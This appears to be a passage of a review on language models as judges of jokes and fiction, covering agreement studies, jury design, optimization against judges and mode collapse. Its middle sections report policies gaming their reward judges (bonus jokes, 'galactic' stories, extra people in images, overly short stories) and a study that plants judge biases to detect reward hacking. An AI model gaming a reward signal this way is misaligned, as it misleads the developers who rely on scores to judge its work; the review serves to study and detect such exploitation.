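In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a prompt with a punchline card, usually a crude one. In an online version, one player sees a prompt and ten punchlines and picks the funniest. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave five models the cards from 4,947 rounds that people had played: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They left out rounds that took the player under ten seconds or over two minutes. Each model played every round twice, with the ten cards in a new random order.

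| Comparison | Same card chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice and player | 10% |
| Model and player | 13–18% |
| Most popular card and player | 19.1% |
| Program trained on players' choices and player | 19.8% |
| Two different models | 21–45% |
| One model's first and second choices | 50–63% |

All five models beat chance, but none did as well as a rule that ignores the prompt and picks whichever card wins most often in other games. The rule had an advantage, since it drew on 84,110 rounds by other players, while the models saw no examples.

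Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have converged on a sense of humor that differs from people's. The agreement figures alone don't prove this. Two programs that always picked the crowd's favorite card would always agree with each other, but they would match individual players only as often as players choose the favorite, which might be 20% of the time. The data include only one player per round, so they can't be used to measure how often two people would pick the same card. Better evidence is that the models did worse than the popularity rule, along with the kinds of cards they chose.

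Another language model had labeled the cards by topic. Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok chose cards about bodies and bodily functions 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for players. These four also chose sexual cards more often than players did, while GPT-5.2 chose them less often. All five models chose fewer cards about politics and society (6% to 8%, compared with 14% for players) and about identity (3% to 5%, compared with 10%). Fettach and colleagues think safety training may have discouraged the models from choosing these cards, but they didn't test this.

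The models also favored cards in certain positions. DeepSeek chose the third card too often, Grok the last and Claude the early ones, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini had weaker biases. A simple formula that used each card's topics and position, but not the prompt, predicted 34% to 36% of the choices by Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, 24% of Claude's and 17% of GPT-5.2's. Position bias can't explain why the models agreed with each other, because Fettach and colleagues compared one model's choice in the first run with another's in the second, when the cards were in a different order. Position bias would therefore have lowered the agreement, though shared preferences for certain topics could have raised it.

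These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to build a humor jury from such models. The two models that agreed most chose the same card in 45% of rounds, and no model matched the player in more than about 18%. So in at least 27% of rounds, those two models agreed on a card the player had not chosen.

A model with a low average could also match one group of players well and another badly. Fettach and colleagues compared players by gender, race, sexual orientation, politics and location and found no clear differences. But they could identify only 824 players, too few to detect anything but large differences, so the result is inconclusive. The players were also mostly Western and had chosen to play this game.

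### Perceiving qualities and weighting them

A vote shows that judges disagree but not why. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. Judges may perceive two answers differently, for instance by disagreeing about which is more detailed, or they may perceive them the same way but give detail a different weight.

Cao and colleagues had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and also compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and humor. Their main analysis leaves out two small models that mostly picked whichever answer came second. When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the judges split 8–11 over two answers about home workouts, but all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer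 A more insightful.

To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted a formula to each judge's choices:

$$P(\text{judge chooses A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i d_i)}}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if A has more of attribute *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if the comparison is unclear. The weight $w_i$ measures how much the attribute affects the choice, and *b* is a constant. Suppose *b* is 0 and only insight and specificity matter. A judge with weights of 1 for insight and 0.5 for specificity would choose the more insightful workout answer 62% of the time. Swapping the weights would reduce that to 38%, even though the judge would perceive the answers the same way.

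The 85.9% figure covers only the comparisons on which each judge gave the same definite answer in both presentation orders, or 22% of the total. With a single reading of each pair, agreement fell to 69.5%. Agreement also varied by attribute, from 96% on which answer was wordier to 64% on which was more factually accurate. For humor it was 95%, but both judges were consistent on only about 6% of pairs, presumably because few of the answers contained jokes. Agreeing on which answer contains more humor is also easier than agreeing on which is funnier.

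The evidence from people is limited. Seven raters judged 23 pairs overall and compared each pair on two or three attributes. The researchers had chosen 21 of the pairs because the models disagreed about them. The raters agreed on 62.1% of overall choices and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. The same pattern of higher agreement on attributes can occur in people, but a sample this small and selective can't show how common it is.

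Cao and colleagues next kept each judge's attribute comparisons and refitted the weights to the reference labels in each of 17 datasets, which came from people, AI systems or benchmark designers. Average agreement with labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was 3.99 percentage points without one dataset whose labels were easy to predict from differences in style. With 256 labels per dataset, refitting did better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, though fine-tuning did better for three of the four when it used all the training data.

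The best weights also depended on who supplied the labels. Choosing the wordier answer matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another. A developer with a few hundred votes from the target audience might therefore gain more by refitting one judge than by adding several, although none of these experiments compared the two options on jokes.

### Assembling a jury

The easiest way to get more votes is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, so five votes were worth less than 1.05 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

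Using different model families helps, but not much. In Kohli's jury, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three of the most accurate judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

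Combining strong and weak models made the judges more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83. Yet this mixed jury was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model jury of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed jury was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A developer needs to know both how accurate and how independent the judges are.

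Even judges built on different principles can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which output probabilities for a fixed list of answers without explaining them. On essays, dialogues and other rated texts, ordinary language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about half as many repeats. No jury that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

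Another option is to assign each judge a persona, such as a retired teacher or a young man from Texas, but this may change very little. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points across six personas. Weaker judges changed more, but not usefully, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points when it was prompted to be lenient.

Demographic personas can also misrepresent the people they stand for. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, then compared the results with ratings by real groups. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a demographic profile moved the ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority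 groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A jury of such personas could therefore look diverse but represent some groups worse than a judge with no persona would.

A developer also has to decide how to report the jury's judgments. A majority verdict hides disagreement, and an average can too. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the men all chose 2 or 3, while the women's ratings ran from 1 to 5. Reporting how many judges chose each rating shows that difference.

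Disagreement within a jury of models is still a poor substitute for disagreement within an audience. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with 26 language models on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave marks of 1 or 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Twenty-two of the models leaned toward the higher marks, and none consistently gave the lower ones. Three examiners are too few to show how common the minority view is, but a developer who saw only the models' marks would hardly have known it existed.

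The remedy is to calibrate the jury on human votes. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate shared errors and choose a voting rule, and Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. For jokes, each item needs votes from several members of the target audience. A small check can easily miss a problem. *HumorRank* found no significant difference between a Llama judge's agreement with two human raters and the agreement between people, but it used only 90 pairs of jokes and could have missed a sizable difference. The developer should also compare the jury with its best member on pairs not used to choose that member. If the single judge does as well, the money for the other judges would be better spent on human votes.

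## Optimizing against a judge and detecting exploitation

A judge that does well on ordinary jokes can still fail once a system starts choosing or writing jokes for their scores. The risk depends on how strongly the system optimizes for the score. Picking the best of several finished jokes is mild optimization, while reinforcement learning is much stronger because it changes the model that writes the jokes.

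### Picking the best of 50

For their SemEval-2026 entry, Tikhonov and Ivanov generated many jokes and selected from them. For each task, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) wrote a total of 50 jokes by listing associations, expanding the list and merging the results. A program then removed jokes that broke the contest's rules and kept one from each cluster of near-duplicates.

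A preference model then picked the winner. To build it, the researchers had a language model describe how the two jokes in each training pair differed, then condensed several thousand of these descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. For a new pair, a language model marked which joke had more of each feature, and a formula fitted to people's votes predicted which one the audience would prefer.

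The organizers' simple baseline ranked at least as high as this entry in every language, so the contest is weak evidence that selection helped. A direct test would compare the selected joke with one drawn at random from the same 50, but Tikhonov and Ivanov don't report one.

They tested whether the preference model works for other audiences. When trained on Reddit votes, it predicted Humor Arena votes 51% of the time, which is about chance. When trained on paid raters' votes, it predicted them 66% of the time. Selecting with a model trained on the wrong audience's votes may therefore be no better than picking at random. They had hoped to tune the model to the contest's own voters, but the schedule prevented them from using the trial votes, so they relied on Humor Arena.

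Selection can only choose jokes that the generator already writes. Picking the best of 50 can make a joke at most 50 times as likely as before.

### Why a good judge fails under pressure

Suppose a judge's score for a joke is the audience's true opinion plus a random error, and both have a variance of 1. This judge puts 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is about as good as the trained judges in earlier sections. On average, the top-scoring joke of 50 will score 3.2 points above the mean, but the audience will like it only 1.6 points more than an average joke, so selection helps half as much as the score suggests. The other 1.6 points are error, because the joke that scores highest out of 50 is usually one the audience likes and the judge overrates.

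The damage is worse when the errors depend on a particular feature of the text. Suppose one joke in 1,000 ends with a pointless extra joke, and the judge overrates these by 3 points. This would hardly affect the judge's score on an ordinary accuracy test, since only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one such joke. But if all the other jokes score the same, picking the highest-scoring of 50 jokes will select a flawed one whenever the 50 include one, which happens 4.9% of the time.

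Reinforcement learning can go much further. As an earlier section explained, the ideal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$. With β = 3, an extra 3 points multiplies the probability by $e^9$, or about 8,100, before rescaling:

$$\frac{0.001 \times e^{9}}{0.999 + 0.001 \times e^{9}} \approx 0.89$$

So 89% of the trained policy's jokes would have the flaw, even though the judge is just as accurate on ordinary jokes as before.

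### Jokes about the devil

The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, an online bibliography, lists a 2025 experiment by a writer called agg. In rough outline, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring jokes more likely.

At first, agg asked GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon began repeating classic jokes. That was reasonable, since classic jokes are funny and the instructions didn't penalize copying. So agg wrote a more detailed rubric that also gave points for originality.

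The scores rose steadily, and the jokes became absurd. Qwen began adding "bonus jokes" at the end. A bonus about a tiny alien spaceship apparently helped one joke get 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality from GPT-4.1.

Agg decided that originality was counting for too much and went back to a single funniness score, telling GPT-4.1 to consider originality when setting it. The scores rose again, and the best jokes reached 9 out of 10. But several were about the devil scamming people, one of them with a timeshare in hell. Agg restarted from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and got another absurd joke, though the instructions contained no request for absurdity.

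The jokes visibly drifted, but no panel rated them, so the evidence that they got less funny is one person's opinion. A follow-up rewarded another model for *unfunny* jokes, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. The judge gave 10 out of 10 to a joke whose punchline was a long string of meaningless characters. That score was arguably right, but the text was hardly a joke.

### Stories about the galaxy

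In a larger experiment with fiction, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories for 12,414 prompts, using a reward model released with *LitBench*, the test built from Reddit votes. The Qwen model wrote 512 stories at each of 200 steps, so the reward model scored about 102,000 in total. Every few steps, the researchers tested the Qwen model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an outside benchmark that grades 96 stories on 22 criteria.

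The reward rose throughout training, but the benchmark score rose to 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost all the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The policy writes out its reasoning before each story, and the reward model never scores that reasoning. Even so, the share of reasoning that mentioned the Reddit forum behind the prompts grew from 1% to 59%.

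Nobody knows why the reward model favored such stories. Perhaps space adventures did well on the forum, and the reward model treated a sign of popularity as a cause of it. A single story about a galactic empire is fine, but a reward model that scores each story separately can't penalize a word for recurring across all of them.

### Pictures with uninvited people

The exploitation took a different form in images. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 800,000 image comparisons, then used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As an outside check, they tracked PickScore, an older model of people's image preferences that was not used in the training.

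PickScore and the reward both rose at first. Later, PickScore leveled off or fell, while the reward fluctuated or plateaued. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt and tended to use an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt specified realism.

The added people are clearly errors, because someone who asks for an empty beach doesn't want a woman standing on it, even if the picture is attractive. The drift toward anime is harder to judge, because a prompt that doesn't name a style leaves the choice open, and some users like anime. Liu and colleagues show examples of both patterns but don't report how common they were.

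They also found that the reward model tended to give more weight to beauty than to following the prompt, which may help explain the added people. They recommend combining the reward model with a separate measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. Penalties for moving too far from the starting model delayed the exploitation but did not rule it out.

### High marks for nonsense

A judge can have serious blind spots before anyone trains a policy against it. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He started with three plain sentences about a man who sees a surveillance camera while walking down a rainy street. He then made the text stranger by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate each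 version's literary quality out of 10.

Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed its rating, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The size of the effect is unclear because the report doesn't include the scores.

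Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, agreed that the trick bypasses a model's judgment but doubted that people are so different. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. He may be right, since I. A. Richards's students also admired bombastic verse, and a human panel might well give some of Heilig's passages a good mark. Human ratings of the same passages would test this, but AFP mentions none.

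A model judge is riskier to train against than human readers, even if people are just as easy to fool. A policy can try 100,000 stories on one judge in a single run, and every copy of that judge has the same weakness. Human readers tire long before that, and what fools one of them may not fool the next. Shevlin himself warned that processes with little human oversight, such as the use of language models to review journal submissions, could be "ripe for exploitation".

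Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognize them, though a newer model might also have learned them from the web. Either way, a project should keep some test passages private.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues tried to catch bad habits while training was still running. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to be rewarding. If it found the same flaw in stories for at least two prompts, it could add a description to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checked every new story against the list:

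$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

The researchers compared a run that used the penalties with one that didn't:

| Training | Reward model's score near the end | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 kinds of penalty for stories. At step 15, it added one for stray foreign characters and broken phrases mid-sentence. At step 40, it added one for stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, such as a sheep whose existence keeps a continent from being destroyed. The same drift may have produced "galactic", although no penalty mentions the word. At step 95, it added one for villains who change their minds after a short speech.

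The improvement looks substantial, but GLM 5.2 also graded the outside benchmark, so the policy could have scored better partly by avoiding whatever GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues had two other models regrade the conversations from their counseling experiment, and both sets of grades confirmed the advantage, but they don't report the same check for stories. The evidence for the decline without penalties is stronger, because GLM 5.2 had no influence on that run and anyone can count how often "galactic" appears.

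Some of the penalties are literary opinions. One applies to stories that repeat a line from the prompt as a refrain, and another to stories in which a whole society stands for a single emotion, though good writers do both. A penalty can suppress a trick, but it also adds the taste of the model that wrote it to the reward.

Penalties also come late by design, since a flaw has to appear in several stories before GLM 5.2 can describe it. A half-point deduction may also be too small. If a gimmicky twist ending raises the reward model's score by 0.8, the story still gains 0.3 after the penalty.

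Stopping the run without penalties at its peak would have recovered much of the benefit of adding them. That run peaked at 58.9, 4.1 points above its final score, while the run with penalties finished 5.7 points above that same final score. But someone would have to recognize the peak, and the reward doesn't show it.

### Detailed rubrics

A rubric spells out what counts as good writing, so it might be harder to exploit than a single score. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rubric awards up to 100 points for six qualities, including character, voice and narrative arc, and subtracts up to 151 for ten kinds of flaw, including clichés and confused points of view. They also put one human-written story in every group of six, so that the model always had a strong example to learn from.

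The rubric still had loopholes. Models trained toward the positive qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Stories that were too short got inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences to criticize, so the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length. A story half the requested length keeps 71% of its reward.

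Two readers rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 67.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval, 55% to 80%). So a detailed rubric can produce real gains. But the readers still found some of the language heavy, full of jargon or "try hard", despite the penalty for overwrought language, and they noticed contradictory details.

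### Rewards for surprise and relevance

According to many theories of humor, a joke sets up an expectation, breaks it, and then makes sense in an unexpected way. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026) turned part of this idea into a reward. The system wrote New Yorker cartoon captions from text descriptions of the cartoons and edited news headlines to make them funny. Its reward came from a humor judge trained on human ratings and from a formula that balances surprise against relevance to the topic.

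Depending on how Lange weighted the rewards, the system either did no better than a model trained only on good human examples or collapsed into degenerate text. Two other training methods stopped improving at the same level, which suggests that the rewards were the problem. In 920 rankings, people strongly preferred human captions and did not rate the reward-trained captions above those of the simpler model.

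Lange concludes that both rewards detected incongruity but not whether the joke resolves it. In one contest, readers preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which works only for someone who sees the hunters in the cartoon as skin parasites. The humor judge gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a skin joke that doesn't need that connection.

Random words are surprising, so a reward for surprise needs something else to exclude nonsense. Rewarding relevance excludes some of it, but a caption can mention everything in the cartoon and still make no sense as a joke. The experiment used a weak humor judge, and a reward that measured whether a joke makes sense on a second reading might do better.

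### Fresh human ratings

The most obvious remedy is to show people the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on their answers, but none of these experiments tested it. Baldo and colleagues came closest, in their counseling work. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good reply and a reply that triggered a penalty, and added them to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model.

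The new reward model was no harder to exploit. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before, and the policy again raised its reward, mostly through new tricks, while its benchmark score fell. But automatic scores and the penalty checker had chosen the preferred replies, so the new pairs could teach the reward model only about flaws that the system had already found. People reading the latest replies might have objected to other flaws.

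When a project collects fresh ratings, some pairs should compare a new story with one from an earlier checkpoint, or with an edited copy that lacks the suspicious feature. If every story contains "galactic", raters' choices between them can't teach the reward model that the word adds nothing. The project also needs to keep some ratings out of training as an independent check.

### Who scores the outside benchmark?

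Researchers usually detect exploitation by comparing the reward with some outside measure, which is often another model:

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Outside check | Who scored the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's jokes | GPT-4.1 | Reading the jokes | The experimenter |
| Baldo and colleagues, stories | Reward model trained on Reddit votes | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | GLM 5.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, images | Reward model trained on human preferences | PickScore | Another model trained on human preferences |
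| Rajendhran and colleagues, stories | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric | Five benchmarks and a blind test | GPT-5.4 and Gemini models; two people for the blind test |
| Lange, captions | Humor judge and a formula | 920 rankings | People |

A model can still be a useful check. PickScore detected the problem with the images even though it is slightly less accurate than the reward model it was checking (69.5% against 71.5% on four sets of human preferences). But if PickScore also scores pictures of people too highly, it would have detected the problem too late.

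The story-writing model's results show how far a model judge can differ from human readers. Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied the training reward, also compared stories by different models in pairs. Based on the resulting ratings, the trained model should beat its untrained version 87% of the time and the larger Qwen3.5-27B 68% of the time. In the blind test with human readers, it won 67.5% and 51% of the time. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts were different and careless votes pull human results toward 50%. Still, the human readers saw no clear advantage over the larger model.

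As Rajendhran and colleagues argue, self-preference can't explain the ratings, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below the trained model's. But the trained model would also rank higher if it had learned to exploit Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. Using a judge from another company helps rule this out only if that judge has different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 also scored the trained model above Qwen3.5-27B on the training rubric, by 52.1 to 42.8.

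Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where a model-scored benchmark failed to reveal a problem. They deliberately biased a judge toward self-praising answers and trained a small model against it. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training with no added bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the added bias.

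### Warning signs

Because Wang and colleagues had planted the biases themselves, they could measure when exploitation began. They tried four biases on two sets of tasks, neither about humor. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In all but one of those runs, the shortcut became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. A run that shows no exploitation at step 200 may therefore develop it later, and a project that checks only every 100 steps could miss most of the change.

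Biases toward features that already tended to appear in good answers caused problems sooner. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for humor, policies will exploit a bias toward absurdity early, since many good jokes are absurd.

The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while people's ratings stay flat or fall. Human ratings are slow to collect, so a project should also watch for signs that are quicker to measure. A program can count how many outputs contain each word or opening phrase and compare the counts with those of the starting model. This check would have flagged "galactic" without any judgment about quality. The same comparison should cover length, endings and the policy's reasoning.

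Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts among the highest-scoring outputs. Someone should read these outputs regularly, since training is about to make others like them more common. Agg's bonus jokes would have stood out after a few minutes of reading.

When a feature looks suspicious, the project can remove it and score the text again. If deleting the bonus joke lowers the score by two points and readers don't miss it, the judge is rewarding padding. The same test can reveal faults that nobody would think to put in a rubric. When Lange removed the @ character from 642 captions, the humor judge's score rose for 70.5% of them.

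### When to stop

A team should write down its stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. One workable rule is to save a checkpoint every 20 steps or so and have it respond to prompts not used in training. Members of the target audience compare its outputs with those of the best checkpoint so far, without knowing which is which. If the new checkpoint clearly wins, it becomes the best. If two checkpoints in a row fail to win clearly, the team stops training and keeps the best one, even if the reward is still rising.

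With one vote on each of 400 prompts, a checkpoint needs about 54% of the votes for a clear win, if the project accepts a 5% chance of a false one. Suppose the audience would really choose the new checkpoint's jokes 55% of the time. The rule allows one failure because one check would miss this improvement about 36% of the time, while two independent checks would both miss it only 13% of the time.

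If a pattern appears suddenly, such as one unusual word in a fifth of all stories, developers should pause the run immediately. They can then fix the reward and restart from a checkpoint saved before the pattern appeared.

Before release, new raters should compare the chosen checkpoint with the original model on new prompts, because the highest score among ten checkpoints, like the highest score among 50 jokes, is probably due partly to luck.

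## Why outputs become alike even when the judge is accurate

A policy's outputs can become alike even when the judge's scores match what people like. A better judge won't help then, because the problem isn't that the judge overrates something, as it did with stories containing the word "galactic" in the previous section. Asking people to rate the latest outputs may not reveal the problem, because each joke is about as good as its score suggests. Raters would notice only if they read dozens of the jokes together. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model narrows to a few outputs where many good ones exist.

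### A joke that nobody loves

Suppose an audience consists of three equal groups with different senses of humor. Each group rates its own favorite joke 9 out of 10 and the other two groups' favorites 2 out of 10. Everyone rates a fourth, milder joke 6.5.

| Joke | Group A | Group B | Group C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favorite | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| B's favorite | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4.3 |
| C's favorite | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.3 |
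| Mild joke | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The mild joke has the highest mean, and it beats each group's favorite by two votes to one. A judge that scores it highest is accurate. If a company has to print one joke on a poster, it should print that one. But a chatbot talks to people one at a time, and telling each person their group's favorite would raise the average rating from 6.5 to 9.

Strong training pressure turns this moderate lead into near-total dominance. Winning by two votes to one puts the mild joke 0.69 points above each of the others on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the starting model tells all four jokes equally often, the ideal policy tells the mild one 40% of the time when the training pressure β is 1, 91% when it is 5 and 99.7% when it is 10.

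The stopping rule in the previous section wouldn't prevent this, because it relies on raters comparing one output with another. A checkpoint that tells only the mild joke would get 62.5% of the votes against one that tells all four jokes equally often, counting each tie as half a vote.

### When the vote favors a divisive joke

The way people's opinions are combined can determine whether training favors the mild joke or a divisive one. Suppose 60% of an audience rates a divisive joke 9, the other 40% rates it 2, and everyone still rates the mild joke 6.5. The mild joke has the higher mean, 6.5 to 6.2, so training on average ratings would favor it. But the divisive joke wins the vote 60 to 40, so training on votes would favor that one instead. As an earlier example showed, strong training makes a model choose an option with a 60–40 lead almost every time, so 40% of users would keep hearing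 a joke they rate 2.

With more than two jokes, the winner also depends on what else is in the pool. A freely fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks jokes by how often they would beat a randomly drawn rival, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fitting the model adjusts each joke's score until its predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual share, so a joke with a larger share of wins gets a higher score.

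Suppose the pool also contains a dull joke that everyone rates 4. The table shows how often each joke wins:

| Joke | Against divisive | Against mild | Against dull | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Dull | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mild joke now ranks first, although the divisive joke still beats it head to head. If raters see each pair equally often, the mild joke's fitted score is 0.31 higher than the divisive joke's. The formula therefore predicts that the mild joke will beat the divisive one 58% of the time, but it actually wins 40%.

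In this example, the mild joke ranks first whenever dull jokes make up more than a fifth of the pool, and the divisive joke ranks first otherwise, even though nobody's taste changes. Halpern and colleagues point out that this sensitivity matters for language models because they often write many near-copies of one answer, and each copy counts as another rival. A modified formula can give less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but someone still has to decide which answers are close enough to count as copies.

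If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the result follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat. The divisive joke beats both of its rivals, so it comes first whatever the proportions in the pool. The same opinions can therefore produce a policy that tells the mild joke or one that tells the divisive joke, depending on whether developers discard the minority choices, a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

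Real reward models follow the Borda count only roughly, because they have to score new jokes with the same parameters they use for old ones. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple reward models of this kind can even rank an output above one that every rater prefers. Still, reward models are open to the standard criticism of the Borda count, that it tends to favor bland outputs over distinctive ones.

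### Familiarity as a tiebreaker

Averaging narrows a policy's outputs when people disagree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that outputs also narrow when everyone agrees that several jokes are equally good, because raters tend to prefer familiar text when quality is otherwise equal. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have met often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

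To put a number on familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use a base model, meaning a language model that has learned only to predict text. The more probable the base model finds a joke, the more typical the joke is. If *p* is that probability and *q* is the joke's true quality, the reward becomes

$$r = q + a \ln p$$

where *a* is the strength of the bias. Let *b* be the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model (the 1/β of earlier sections), and suppose that the base model is the starting model. The ideal policy multiplies each joke's starting probability by $e^{r/b}$, so

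$$\text{new probability} \propto p \times e^{(q + a \ln p)/b} = p^{\,1+a/b} \times e^{q/b}$$

Among equally good jokes, the last factor is the same and cancels, so each joke's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + *a*/*b*. Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and training leaves the jokes' relative proportions unchanged. Any positive bias raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from rare jokes to common ones.

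Suppose a starting model tells four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and *a* is twice *b*, which makes the exponent 3. The cubes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 64, 27, 8 and 1, which add up to 100, so after training the model tells the jokes 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time. The last joke has almost disappeared, although it is as good as the others.

Zhang and colleagues estimated *a* from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Making an answer one standard deviation more typical raised its odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

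In four other preference datasets, the winning response was also the more typical one about 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. But these comparisons didn't hold quality constant, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4.

The HelpSteer estimates are good evidence that typical answers win more often, but they don't show how much a joke-writing model's range would narrow. For one thing, the raters judged helpfulness, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. If the clearer answer also tends to be more typical, some of the apparent bias is a sensible preference for clear writing.

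The estimate of 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated *a* using the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a 20-token joke, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.03 on the total. With *b* at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.3 instead of 6.7, and the most common of the four jokes would rise from 40% to only 44%. The bias could be stronger for jokes than for helpful answers, but nobody has estimated it for jokes.

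### Asking for several jokes at once

Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, and each time it told the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". They then asked for five jokes together with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. The five jokes were all different. One described cold brew as coffee that took a gap year to find itself.

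Their explanation is that a request for one joke has one most typical answer, while the most typical answer to a request for five jokes is a varied list. Asking for probabilities should increase variety further by prompting the model to reproduce the range of text it learned from. In a simpler test, a model asked directly to name a US state answered "California" 95% of the time. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

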